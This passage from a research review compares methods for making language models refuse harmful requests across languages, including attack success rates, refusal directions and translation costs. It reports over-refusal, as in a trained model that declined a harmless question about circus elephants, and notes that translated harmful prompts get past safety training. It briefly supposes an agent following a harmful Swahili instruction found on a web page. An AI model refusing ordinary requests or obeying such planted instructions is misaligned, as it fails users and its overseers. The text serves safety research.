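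The paper gives no such split for the original model, so the fall from 94.92% to 63.81% cannot show how much less harmful help Qwen 3 gives. It does show that the number of safe, coherent answers rose from 16 to 114.

In one printed example, a parent asks in Swahili what to charge men for sex with an 18-year-old daughter. The original model reasoned in English that the question was about contributions to a wedding, then answered by repeating one Swahili phrase. After MSD, the model recognized in its reasoning that the request was about selling sex and began to check whether it was illegal or harmful, but its answer was still rambling, meaningless Swahili. Qin and colleagues label the original reasoning unsafe, though the model had misunderstood the question. MSD seems to have improved the model's understanding of the prompt but not its writing.

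Qwen 3's refusals would probably have counted as safe if they had been in English, the language Qwen 2.5 often used for its refusals after MLC. MSD therefore gets a worse score because Qwen 3 replied in Swahili, although an unintelligible Swahili reply is no more useful to a Swahili speaker than an English one.

### What the teacher needs

Qin and colleagues varied the extra information that the teacher receives in the on-policy version:

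| Teacher's extra information | Llama 3: ASR | Llama 3: MMLU | Qwen 3: ASR | Qwen 3: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (original model) | 21.21% | 48.17% | 21.68% | 64.65% |
| Ready-made refusal | 11.55% | 18.58% | 11.71% | 66.74% |
| English prompt only | 6.98% | 30.31% | 15.59% | 66.18% |
| Instruction to reason in English only | 8.00% | 34.56% | 11.59% | 67.19% |
| English prompt and instruction (MSD) | 2.03% | 48.16% | 10.04% | 66.76% |

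The attack success rates are MultiJail averages, and the MMLU scores are multilingual.

Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal, the closest equivalent to the verified solution in reasoning research, produced a less safe student than MSD did. It also cut Llama 3's knowledge score from 48.17% to 18.58%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer to exam questions it could previously handle. Qin and colleagues suggest that the student learned the shortcut of refusing without working out what the prompt means.

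That explanation covers only part of the table. Llama 3's knowledge score also fell sharply when the teacher had the English prompt alone or the instruction alone, and neither contains a refusal that could be copied. With the English prompt alone, its score in school mathematics fell from 56.04% to 16.00%, below the 30.65% it scored with ready-made refusals. Qwen 3 lost no knowledge in any of these runs. Llama 3 may be easier to damage, and the full MSD context may happen to keep the teacher's probabilities close to what the student would produce anyway.

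The teacher also has to stay frozen. Some versions of self-distillation slowly move the teacher towards the student. When Qin and colleagues tried this on Qwen 3, moving the teacher 5% of the way at each update, the MultiJail average rose from 10.04% to 35.49%. A moving teacher can pick up the student's errors and then reinforce them in the student.

The frozen teacher is fairly safe. With the English prompt and the instruction, the untrained Llama 3 had a MultiJail average of 3.75%, and Qwen 3 had 5.68%. A developer could get similar protection without training, but would have to translate every incoming prompt and add the instruction. Llama 3's student was safer than its teacher, at 2.03%, while Qwen 3's student was less safe than its teacher.

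### Chinese as the anchor

MSD does not require English as the source language. With Chinese prompts and a Chinese instruction for the teacher, Qwen 3's MultiJail average was 11.79% after on-policy MSD and 10.74% after off-policy MSD, compared with 10.04% and 9.90% with English. Qin and colleagues tested this only on Qwen 3, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text.

The safest language may not be the best anchor for MSD, because the anchor also has to help the teacher understand the prompt and reason about it. Qwen 3 may do that better in English, although before training it was safer in Chinese (6.35%) than in English (13.65%), and MPO worked better with Chinese as the anchor on an earlier Qwen. Nobody has tried MSD with an anchor as weak as Bengali, which made Llama much less safe under MPO.

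### The risk of over-refusal

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher may refuse too much and refer to tests on harmless prompts, but they report no refusal rates. There is some reason for concern in related work by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, which used self-distillation to make a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 4B, safer. Their teacher received written safety rules. A judge compared the trained model's answers with the original's, so a 50% win rate means no change. The trained model won 64.52% of comparisons on safety but only 25.00% on helpfulness. When the teacher received ready-made answers instead, the trained model did worse than the original on both safety (44.66%) and helpfulness (14.40%).

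Wen and colleagues trace the problem to the teacher, whose answers became short and cautious once it had the rules. Their loss made this worse by heavily penalising the student for any wording to which the teacher assigned a low probability. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained that many experts consider them abusive, while the trained model declined to help.

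MSD's teacher gets only the English prompt and the instruction, with no safety rules, so it may be less likely to refuse harmless prompts. Unlike MPO, MSD needs no responses, so a developer can easily counter such refusals by translating harmless prompts and adding them to the training data. If the teacher answers these prompts helpfully in English, the student would learn to do the same.

### What the pairing requires

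Bu and colleagues argue that pairwise alignment is hard to extend to many languages because it takes substantial resources. MSD shows that part of this burden comes from particular methods, since unlike SDRRL and MPO, it needs no target-language responses. It still pairs each target-language prompt with its English version, and no term in its loss compares two target languages, such as Arabic and Bengali. Qin and colleagues put MSD's response-data cost at zero, but training takes longer because the model must write its own answers. One pass over the data took 2.10 hours for Llama 3 on a single graphics processor, compared with 1.35 hours for DPO. When both methods had 30 minutes, MSD still reached a much lower MultiJail average (2.69% against 11.09%).

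An outside teacher's responses can also do harm. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 8B and a small Gemma on refusals that OpenAI's o1-mini wrote for about 28,000 XSafety prompts. Attack success rates on MultiJail rose by up to 16.6 percentage points. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, whereas Qin and colleagues updated the whole model, so the source of the responses may not be the only reason for the difference in results. In Qin and colleagues' own runs, SFT on GPT-4o's responses made Llama 3 safer.

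MSD requires a model that is already safe in the anchor language. Qin and colleagues warn that if the teacher fails in English, the student may reproduce or amplify its failures. The Grok models without step-by-step reasoning were often unsafe in English, so they would make poor teachers. The model must also be able to use the extra context well.

The method also depends on good translations of the prompts, because a mistranslation gives the teacher and the student different requests. Professional translators had proofread the XSafety prompts, so these results do not show how well MSD works with raw machine translation. A developer who wanted to add Pashto would have to find or commission good translations, or rely on transfer, which Llama 3 achieved in Swahili but Qwen 3 mostly did not.

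## Whether shared internal representations lead to the same refusals

MSD trains a model to reproduce particular answers, while consistency objectives such as MLC act on its representations. These objectives are based on the assumption that the more similarly a model represents two translations, the more similarly it will respond to them. Bu and colleagues treat the two similarities as proportional and cite *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* by Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) in support.

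That study is about facts, not safety, and it tests whether consistent answers imply a shared representation. Ifergan and colleagues changed a fact in one language and checked whether the model then gave the new answer in other languages, as it should if it stores a single shared copy. When BLOOM, a multilingual model, answered a factual question correctly in one language, it also did so in a language with a different script 36% of the time on average, but a change carried over only 8.4% of the time. Models can therefore answer consistently without a shared representation. MLC relies on the converse, that a shared representation produces consistent answers, which the study assumes but does not test.

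### Similar vectors, different answers

Two representations can be very similar overall and still differ in the part that determines a refusal. Suppose a representation had only two numbers, one for topic and one for harmfulness, and the model refused whenever the harmfulness number exceeded 0.5. If an English prompt is represented as (10, 1) and its Swahili translation as (10, 0), their cosine similarity is 0.995, but the model refuses only the English one.

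The assumption that shared representations lead to the same refusals is safest at the final layer, where identical vectors must give identical probabilities for the first token of the answer. MLC normally acts on that layer, but only on a projection of the vector, which could omit whatever determines the refusal. If the similarity is in a middle layer, later layers can still process the two prompts differently.

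*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's language 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% by layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. The middle layers had a signal for harm that was shared across languages. But the change that accompanied a refusal came later and was nearly orthogonal to that signal, with a cosine of at most 0.10. Such a model could detect harm in every language and still refuse in only some of them.

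### Four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of failure in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They started with Do-Not-Answer, a set of English prompts that a model should refuse. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the prompts to produce literal versions, then adapted these to the local language and culture to produce localised versions.

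The main measurements cover Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A fourth model, AfriqueQwen 8B, has had no safety training and appears only in plots and sample answers. At layer 16, Oppong and colleagues subtracted the average representation of safe prompts from that of harmful ones. This gives a harm signal r for each language, and they calculated how much of the English signal each target language retains:

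retained component = 100 × (r_English · r_target) / (r_English · r_English)

In English, which served as the control, simple classifiers trained on the models' representations separated safe from harmful prompts with high accuracy. The failures in the other languages therefore could not be explained by the lack of a boundary between safe and harmful prompts in English.

The table gives the cosine similarities between harm signals:

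| Language | English and literal: Mistral | Llama | Qwen | Literal and localised: Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.07 | −0.15 | −0.04 | 0.976 | 0.993 | 0.974 |
| Hausa | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.970 | 0.984 | 0.952 |
| Swahili | −0.15 | 0.46 | −0.02 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.984 |
| Twi | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.996 |

The similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 are all between literal and localised prompts in the same language, such as two Twi versions of one request. Between English and the target languages, only Swahili in Llama shows much similarity, with a retained component of 27%. The other eleven combinations of language and model retain less than 10%, and some values are negative.

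Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode harmful concepts in these languages but don't pass them to the mechanism that triggers refusal. In their view, the models represent the literal and localised versions similarly because they encode the meaning the two share, but neither version activates the English refusal signal.

The measurements are weak evidence for this because the safe prompts came from different sources. The safe Twi prompts, for example, came from a collection of English–Twi sentence pairs, and the English ones from a prompt-safety dataset. Each harm signal therefore also contains the difference between two datasets. If the harm component were identical in English and Twi, with length 1, but each signal also had an unrelated dataset component of length 3, the cosine between the two signals would be only 0.1 and the retained component 10%.

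The same problem inflates the high similarities, because the literal and localised signals are both computed by subtracting the same safe prompts. In this example, the localised prompts could lose all of their harm component and still have a cosine of 0.95 with the literal ones.

The evidence from the models' answers is also mixed. Mistral promised in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods, and Oppong and colleagues argue that it clearly understood the request, but in a note under the example they describe its understanding as limited. They estimated that the models would give a standard refusal only about 1% of the time, a measure that can miss refusals worded differently. The estimate was highest in Hausa (3.6%), the language with the weakest transfer by their geometric measures. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that poor text generation may lower the refusal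 estimates.

### Stronger evidence that models detect harm but do not refuse

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* avoids the mismatch by using translations of the same harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. Three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet a harm signal learned from ten high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, so the test was easier than one with harmless prompts that look dangerous.

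The study then used a classifier to detect harmful prompts from the model's representations. It strengthened the harm signal when the classifier detected harm and removed it otherwise. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language, the refusal rate rose to 67.2% for harmful prompts and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones.

The remaining failures differed between models. In Gemma 2 9B, the classifier missed 93.7% of the harmful prompts that the model still answered. In Qwen2.5 7B, the classifier caught 67.8% of them, and the model answered even with a stronger harm signal. Qwen's failures fit Oppong and colleagues' account much better than Gemma's do.

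### A refusal direction common to many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found much more similarity between languages. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages and calculated a refusal direction for each language, again from the difference between the average representations of the two sets. The directions were roughly parallel. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance with harmful prompts to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The German and Thai directions worked about as well.

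Wang and colleagues write that a shared direction is not enough, because a model also has to separate harmful from harmless prompts. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which was higher in English (0.50 for Llama 3.1 8B) than in German, Thai or Chinese (0.22 to 0.24). But the score predicts refusals poorly. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, although Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

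Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B:

| Language | Compliance with harmful prompts | After strengthening the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

Only the Belarusian direction was closely parallel to the English one. The English direction still had a large effect in Bashkir and Tajik, which suggests that the model can refuse in these languages but that harmful prompts seldom make it do so.

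Ivanova also found that similarity to the English direction peaks at different layers in different languages. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, but was at right angles to it at layer 30. For Tajik, similarity peaked around layers 20 to 25. The near-zero similarities that Oppong and colleagues found at layer 16 therefore do not rule out a shared signal at other layers.

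### Safety Kernel: training a few shared units

In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for individual units instead of a direction. A unit here is one number in the output of a feed-forward block, a component of each layer. For each of six languages (English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali), they selected the 5,000 units that responded most distinctively to harmful prompts. Roughly 1,000 units in Qwen3 8B (0.12% of those examined) and roughly 1,400 in Llama 3.1 8B (0.15%) appeared on all six lists. If the lists were independent, almost certainly no unit would appear on all six.

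Interfering with the shared direction or the shared units weakened refusals in many languages, which suggests that both help to produce refusals.

Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on harmful prompts with safe responses in several languages, but allowed the training to change only the output of the shared units:

new output = W u + M ⊙ (c × B A u)

Here u is the input to a block and W its original weights, which stay fixed. A and B are small trainable matrices, c is a constant, and M is a list of ones and zeros that lets the change through only at the shared units. This is a restricted form of LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small set of added weights. These are the average attack success rates on MultiJail prompts:

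| Languages | Qwen3 8B, original | Qwen3 8B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six used in the search | 16.40% | 7.52% | 26.51% | 5.30% |
| Five left out of the search | 14.41% | 8.95% | 18.67% | 4.76% |
| Javanese alone (left out) | 15.24% | 11.11% | 14.92% | 5.08% |

Of the five languages left out of the search, Javanese provides the only evidence about a low-resource language. The other four were Vietnamese, German, Japanese and Russian. The fine-tuning data may still have included these five languages, so they may not be strictly unseen. In Gemma 2 9B, the average over English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali fell from 10.16% to 1.35%.

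Restricting training to shared units did not itself make the models safer, since ordinary LoRA on the same data gave lower attack success rates, at 5.50% for Qwen3 and 4.71% for Llama. The restriction did protect mathematical performance. Qwen3 scored 56.0% in mathematics before training, 44.4% after ordinary LoRA and 58.0% after the restricted version. Training an equal number of units selected from English alone gave attack success rates of 8.31% and 6.77%, only slightly worse than training the shared units. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from the multilingual training data. Xie and colleagues did not test over-refusal.

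*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) earlier looked for units shared by English and one other language at a time, then trained only the English safety units. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, this method's average attack success rate across four languages on MultiJail was 4.41% for Llama and 2.78% for Gemma, compared with 4.35% and 1.35% for Safety Kernel. Safety Kernel's search across six languages together therefore made almost no difference in Llama. The comparison with MPO is less reliable. Xie and colleagues report the same MPO rates for Llama as the original MPO paper, although the untrained Llama's attack success rate in Bengali was 65.71% in one paper and 49.52% in the other.

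### Do the findings conflict?

The findings are compatible if a model has one refusal mechanism that some languages trigger much more reliably than others. Wang and colleagues found the clearest common structure in languages where models already refuse reliably, while Oppong and colleagues studied languages in which the models had probably received little or no safety training. A harmful Twi prompt might fail to trigger a mechanism that works well in German, and training could make such prompts trigger it.

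Xie and colleagues provide some evidence that the mechanism is available before such training. They averaged the activity of the shared units during safe refusals in English and Chinese, then added this average while the model answered harmful prompts in other languages. The average attack success rate fell from 20.21% to 11.96% in Qwen3 but only from 35.98% to 30.69% in Llama.

It is less certain whether training builds the connection. MLC and Safety Kernel both made models safer in Bengali, but neither study measured whether the Bengali harm signal became more like the English one.

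A refusal mechanism late in the network would also explain why MLC improved safety most when its loss acted on the last few layers. LASA explicitly connects harm to refusal through its classifier and note.

### What would count against consistency objectives

Consistency objectives are meant to raise the similarity between English and Twi representations, so low similarity before training is not evidence against them. High similarity between literal and localised Twi prompts is not evidence against them either, because it does not measure how closely Twi resembles English. If a model represented translations similarly in its middle layers but refused only some of them, that would be a reason not to rely on a loss in those layers, but it would not show that a loss at the final layer fails.

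It would be more damaging if, after MLC training, a model's final-layer representations of Hausa prompts were as similar to the English ones as those of Chinese prompts were, but the model still answered the harmful Hausa prompts unsafely. Bu and colleagues did not report whether the translations with less similar representations were the ones that received unsafe answers. The prompts from Oppong and colleagues would suit such a test, since MLC training included Swahili but not Hausa, Amharic or Twi.

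Researchers could also train MLC on mismatched translations, pairing each English prompt with the Swahili version of a different harmful request. If the model became just as safe, the similarity between true translations could not explain the improvement. MLC's earlier test with damaged translations left most sentences intact, so it does not answer this question.

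## What each further language costs, and how far the results can be compared

Bu and colleagues argue that earlier methods require too many resources to extend to many languages and that MLC does not. Simple arithmetic can check the part of this claim about data and computing. The claim also concerns results, which are harder to compare because studies often report very different scores for the same model on the same prompts.

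### Tokens per language

Bu and colleagues counted how many tokens each method trains on:

| Training | Tokens |
|---|---|
| English DPO | 0.59 million |
| English DPO + MLC | about 1.8 million |
| MPO | about 15 million |
| LDR | about 64 million |

LDR is apparently Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding, a self-improvement method that they cite but did not test for safety.

MLC uses 1.21 million tokens to add nine languages to English DPO, or about 0.13 million per language. MPO uses 15 million tokens for ten languages, or 1.5 million each. At those rates, 100 languages would take about 14 million tokens with MLC and 150 million with MPO. These are extrapolations, since neither method was applied to more than ten languages in these experiments.

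Both token totals grow linearly with the number of languages, but MPO's grows faster because it processes responses in every language. With 2,835 training prompts, MLC's increase works out to about 47 tokens per translated prompt. MPO's total is about 530 tokens per prompt in each language, which covers the prompt and two responses.

But Bu and colleagues gave MPO far more data than its designers, Zhao and colleagues, did. The designers used only 700 preference pairs, 100 in each of seven languages. At 530 tokens per pair, that is about 0.37 million tokens, less than English DPO alone used in the MLC experiments. At 100 pairs each, even 100 languages would take about 5 million tokens. MLC still uses about an eighth as many tokens as MPO for the same number of prompts in ten languages, but most of MPO's 15 million tokens are due to the size of the dataset, and MPO does not need that many.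 Bu and colleagues did not test how few prompts MLC needs.

Computing time is a minor obstacle at this scale. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass over 150 million tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A single data-centre graphics processor can do that in a few hours.

### Would MLC still work with 100 languages?

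Pairwise alignment uses nine language pairs for ten languages and 99 for 100. The number of pairs grows quadratically only if the loss compares every language with every other, rising from 45 to 4,950. Even then, the extra computation is small, because comparing two vectors takes thousands of operations, while processing a prompt takes hundreds of billions. The computation for MLC's singular values also grows roughly with the square of the number of languages, and is just as negligible.

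A more serious problem is that MLC's loss becomes weaker as languages are added. Suppose that every pair of m languages has the same cosine similarity c. The singular values are then

σ₁ = √(1 + (m − 1)c), and √(1 − c) for each of the others

When the cosine similarity c between translations is 0.2, they are still far from aligned. Yet at the recommended temperature of 0.2, the loss is 0.17 for ten languages and only about 0.000001 for 100. With 100 languages, the first singular value is so much larger than the rest that the softmax gives it almost all the weight, which brings the loss close to zero. An all-pairs cosine loss would be 0.8 in both cases.

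Raising the temperature to about 0.58 would bring the loss for 100 languages back to 0.17. That might be enough, but in the ten-language experiments a higher temperature also lowered multilingual knowledge scores. A developer could instead sample ten languages at random for each update, which would keep the loss in the range that Bu and colleagues tested. Neither idea has experimental support yet.

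### The price of responses

Qin and colleagues give costs in dollars. They used GPT-4o to produce the training responses for the methods they compared with MSD:

| Method | Cost of response data |
|---|---|
| SFT | $650 |
| SDRRL | $450 |
| DPO, MPO and other preference methods | $1,200 |
| MSD | $0 |

SFT needs a safe response to each prompt in every language. SDRRL is cheaper because the model writes its own English answers and GPT-4o only translates them. Preference methods need a good and a bad response to each prompt.

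The preference data for the four training languages cost about $300 per language. At that rate, 100 languages would cost $30,000, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a company that trains large models. MPO could cost much less than $1,200, since it used only 100 translated pairs per language.

MSD's figure of zero refers only to responses. Its prompts came from XSafety already translated, so a developer who wanted to train on a language XSafety lacks, such as Pashto or Swahili, would first have to obtain translations. The figure also excludes MSD's longer training time.

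MLC is not in the price list, but it needs responses only in English, so its data for a new language costs about the same as MSD's.

### What a new language requires

| Method | Prompts in the new language | Responses in the new language | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT or DPO on MSafeTemp | Generated from templates | Refusals and helpful answers; pairs for DPO | A generator and a judge that know the language |
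| SDRRL | Translated | One good answer each | 1,000 sentence pairs |
| MPO | Translated | One safe and one unsafe each | The same pairs in English |
| MLC | Translated | None | English safety data with responses |
| MSD | Translated | None | A model that is already safe in English |
| LASA | None | None | Safety data in a few high-resource languages; a classifier that keeps running |

To find out whether a model is safe in Swahili, a developer needs Swahili prompts and a way to grade the answers, even though LASA's row suggests that adding a language takes no further data. Testing takes less data than training, but the data has to be better because a mistranslated test prompt produces a wrong score.

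Machine translation makes most of these requirements cheap to meet for languages such as Swahili and Bengali. But NLLB, the open translation system used in several of these studies, covers only about 200 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. For most of the others, a developer would have to hire people to do this work.

MLC and MSD have their greatest advantage there. By the token counts above, an MPO example contains about 11 times as much text as an MLC prompt. A translator could probably finish 100 short prompts in a day or two, but 100 prompts with two responses each would take weeks. The shorter translation time helps only if the model can already read the language to some extent. If it cannot, MLC would align an English vector with one that encodes almost none of the prompt's meaning, and the easiest thing for the model to learn would be to refuse anything in that language.

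Yang and colleagues trained LASA on data from three translators, and its average attack success rate on MultiJail was 1.7% with GPT-4o, 1.4% with NLLB and 1.9% with Google Translate. These results do not show the effect of poor translations, because LASA trains only on English, Chinese and Korean, which all three translate well. Bu and colleagues used NLLB for Pashto and Kurdish, and MLC's safety rate held up while multilingual knowledge fell. So poor translations may still harm a model even when its safety scores do not show it.

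### A model with two opposite scores

In the MLC experiments, Qwen 2.5 7B looks both extremely dangerous and almost perfectly safe in Swahili after MPO training:

| Qwen 2.5 7B in Swahili | Safety rate, PKU-SafeRLHF (higher is better) | ASR, MultiJail (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.11% | 30.79% |
| English DPO | 7.22% | 25.08% |
| MPO | 4.44% | 0.32% |
| English DPO + MLC | 92.78% | 0.63% |

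After MPO, only 8 of the 180 answers on the first test were safe, but only 1 of the 315 attacks on the second succeeded. The prompts differ between the tests, but not enough to explain such different results.

This is probably because the model mostly wrote nonsense. On PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o has no label for incoherent answers. It is instructed to favour answers that are harmless and follow the user's request, so nonsense can easily get a low score and count as unsafe. On MultiJail, GPT-4o can label nonsense invalid, which lowers the attack success rate if only unsafe answers count as successful attacks.

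This is an inference, because Bu and colleagues do not state how they counted invalid answers, but another study supports it. Qin and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same instructions word for word and counted invalid answers as successful attacks. They report a Swahili rate of 99.05% for the original Qwen 2.5 7B, while the MLC paper reports 30.79%. If the two sets of answers were similar, about two-thirds of them were invalid.

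An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a model gives 5 safe answers, 1 unsafe answer and 94 incoherent ones:

| Treatment of incoherent answers | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successful attacks | 95 / 100 | 95% |
| Count them as failed attacks | 1 / 100 | 1% |
| Leave them out | 1 / 6 | 17% |

All three rules appear in this literature. Shen and colleagues used the third in their early experiment with translated safety data.

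The two tests agree for MLC. Its safety rate of 92.78% means that only a few of its answers could have been incoherent, so incoherence does not explain its low rate on MultiJail. MPO's MultiJail score alone would suggest a remarkable success in Swahili, but the other test suggests that the model had stopped giving coherent answers.

The rule also affects how MSD compares with MLC. After on-policy MSD, Qwen 2.5 had a Swahili attack success rate of 33.33%, made up of 27.62% invalid answers and 5.71% unsafe ones. Invalid answers therefore account for most of the gap with MLC, whose rate was 0.63%. MLC still does better on unsafe answers alone, but unlike MSD, it used Swahili prompts in training.

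### Four scores for one untrained model

All four papers tested the original Qwen 2.5 7B on MultiJail, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Study | Incoherent answers | ASR, English | ASR, Bengali | ASR, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bu and colleagues | Separate label, apparently not counted | 7.30% | 33.02% | 30.79% |
| Yang and colleagues | No separate label | 4% | 27% | 56% |
| Qin and colleagues | Counted as successful attacks | 7.30% | 34.92% | 99.05% |
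| Zhao and colleagues | Counted as successful attacks | 12.70% | 73.02% | 98.10% |

The Swahili column fits the different rules well, but the Bengali column doesn't. For Bengali, Zhao and colleagues report more than twice the rate that Qin and colleagues do, although both count incoherent answers in the same way. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the answers into English before judging them, and there may be other differences in how the models generated their answers. The 38-point gap between these two measurements of an untrained model is larger than most of the improvements these papers report.

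Two papers that name the same dataset may also have used different tests. Bu and colleagues tested on 180 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts held out from the collection they trained on. Qin and colleagues tested on 500 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, chosen because both of the dataset's responses to each prompt were seriously unsafe. Their training prompts came from a different dataset, XSafety.

Judges add further noise. Qin and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 regrade 280,000 answers to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts that GPT-4o had already graded. The three judges all agreed on 85% of the answers and split two to one on 13%, which is a lot of disagreement when the better methods differ by only a few points. On Llama 3, MPO did better than rDPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy data, when GPT-4o was the judge (4.38% against 6.44%, where lower is better), but worse when GPT-5.5 was (2.38% against 1.41%).

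There is also little human evidence to settle such disagreements in low-resource languages. Yang and colleagues report 80% agreement between GPT-4o and humans for Swahili, which would be 16 of 20 answers if their sample was divided evenly among the ten languages. Translating the answers into English first lowered agreement to 75%, which would be one answer fewer.

### Reproductions that disagree

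Researchers who propose a method usually rerun older ones for comparison. For MPO on Qwen 2.5 7B, these reruns produced very different results in Swahili:

| Study | Languages in MPO's training | Original ASR | ASR after MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Seven, including Swahili | 98.10% | 92.38% |
| Bu and colleagues | Ten, including Swahili | 30.79% | 0.32% |
| Yang and colleagues | English, Chinese, Korean | 56% | 46% |
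| Qin and colleagues | English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali | 99.05% | 56.51% |

The LASA paper reports 46% for MPO in Swahili, a language MPO had not been trained on. The figure shows how little MPO's effect spread to that language, not how MPO performs when used as intended, with Swahili preference pairs.

The first and last rows are harder to reconcile. Both studies counted incoherent answers as successful attacks, but MPO did far better in the run without any Swahili data. Qin and colleagues used different prompts and had GPT-4o write the responses. They also tried learning rates, which set the size of each training update, up to 20 times the highest that Zhao and colleagues tried. Larger updates could have changed the model's Swahili much more, but they could also have worsened results in other languages. In the same run, the rate in Javanese rose from 15.56% to 31.43%, whereas in the MLC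 paper's version of MPO it fell from 10.16% to 2.86%.

MPO training made Gemma 2 9B safer in the original MPO paper but less safe in the MLC paper. In the first, the attack success rate in Swahili fell from 14.60% to 7.94%. In the second, the safety rate on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 94.44% to 76.67%.

The reported results for SDRRL differ just as much. Bu and colleagues report that it cut Qwen 2.5 7B's English MMLU score from 76.37% to 31.57%, not far above guessing. For the same model, Qin and colleagues report a fall from 73.71% to 73.09% on the English part of their version of the test, and from 58.26% to 57.34% over all 15 languages. They did find a much larger drop for Llama 3, whose multilingual average fell from 48.17% to 34.28%.

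Qwen probably kept most of its knowledge despite the collapse in the MLC paper. Its average score in the nine languages absent from the training fell only from 57.37% to 55.42%, and it could still answer exam questions in German and Korean. It may have stopped answering English questions in the format that the scoring program requires.

The two papers also report opposite effects of SDRRL on Qwen's safety in English. In the MLC paper, the model's safety rate fell from 93.33% to 57.22%, while in the MSD paper its attack success rate on MultiJail improved from 7.30% to 0.63%.

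Bu and colleagues acknowledge that some older methods may do worse in their experiments than in the original papers because of differences in data quality. They write that this does not affect their comparison of how unevenly the methods protect different languages, but it probably does. If a rerun leaves a model writing nonsense in Swahili, the model's uneven protection may come from that rerun rather than from pairwise alignment in general. MLC's gains over English DPO are more reliable because both runs used the same English data and the same judge.

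None of the four papers compares MLC, LASA and MSD with one another. The closest available comparison is Qwen 2.5 7B in Javanese, a low-resource language that all three left out of their training:

| Method | Training languages | Original ASR, Javanese | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLC | Ten, five of them low-resource | 10.16% | 0.32% |
| LASA | Three, all high- or medium-resource | 8% | 0% |
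| MSD, on-policy | Four, one of them low-resource | 15.56% | 3.81% |

MSD's figures include invalid answers, and LASA's appear to come from only about 100 prompts. All three methods clearly helped, but the table cannot show which helped most.

### Which kinds of generalisation researchers have tested

The table covers the experiments in which each method or dataset first appeared. SDRRL is missing because its designers ran no safety tests.

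| | MSafeTemp | MPO | MLC | LASA | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen low-resource languages | Several, including Hausa and Zulu | No | Javanese | Swahili, Bengali, Javanese | Swahili, Javanese |
| Prompts from a new source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Largest model trained | 8B | 9B in the main tests | 9B | 32B | 8B |
| Over-refusal | Yes, in 60 languages | No | No | No | Paper refers to tests |
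| Culturally specific harms | Partly, through local terms | No | No | No | No |
| Safety over several turns or in agents | No | No | No | No | No |
| Training for properties other than safety | No | No | No | No | No |

Generalisation to new prompts has been tested most thoroughly, but the new prompts come from sources that resemble the old ones. MultiJail, HarmBench and PKU-SafeRLHF all consist mainly of direct English requests that were later translated. Two tests use less similar prompts, with mixed-language prompts for MPO and emoji prompts for LASA.

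The evidence on unseen languages is better for LASA and MSD than for MLC, because LASA and MSD were both tested on Swahili without being trained on it. MSafeTemp was tested on the widest range of unseen languages, 16 in all, although some have close relatives in the training data. The RefusEU experiments included models of up to 70 billion parameters, but only with European languages. English-only training transferred less well in the 70B model than in the 8B one, so results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

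The most important gap for everyday users is over-refusal. The results for MPO, MLC and LASA cannot show whether the models still answer innocent questions in Bengali. The risk is real, because SFT on MSafeTemp increased over-refusal outside English.

The alignment could also fail in long conversations and in agents, but these experiments don't show whether it does. MPO, MLC and MSD train on single requests, and MLC aligns the vector at the end of a short prompt. In a long conversation, that vector also depends on everything said before, possibly in another language. An agent might receive an English instruction from its user and then read a web page with a harmful instruction in Swahili. MPO and LASA were tested on MT-Bench, which includes multi-turn conversations but measures the quality of the answers, not their safety.

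### Consistency in facts and reasoning

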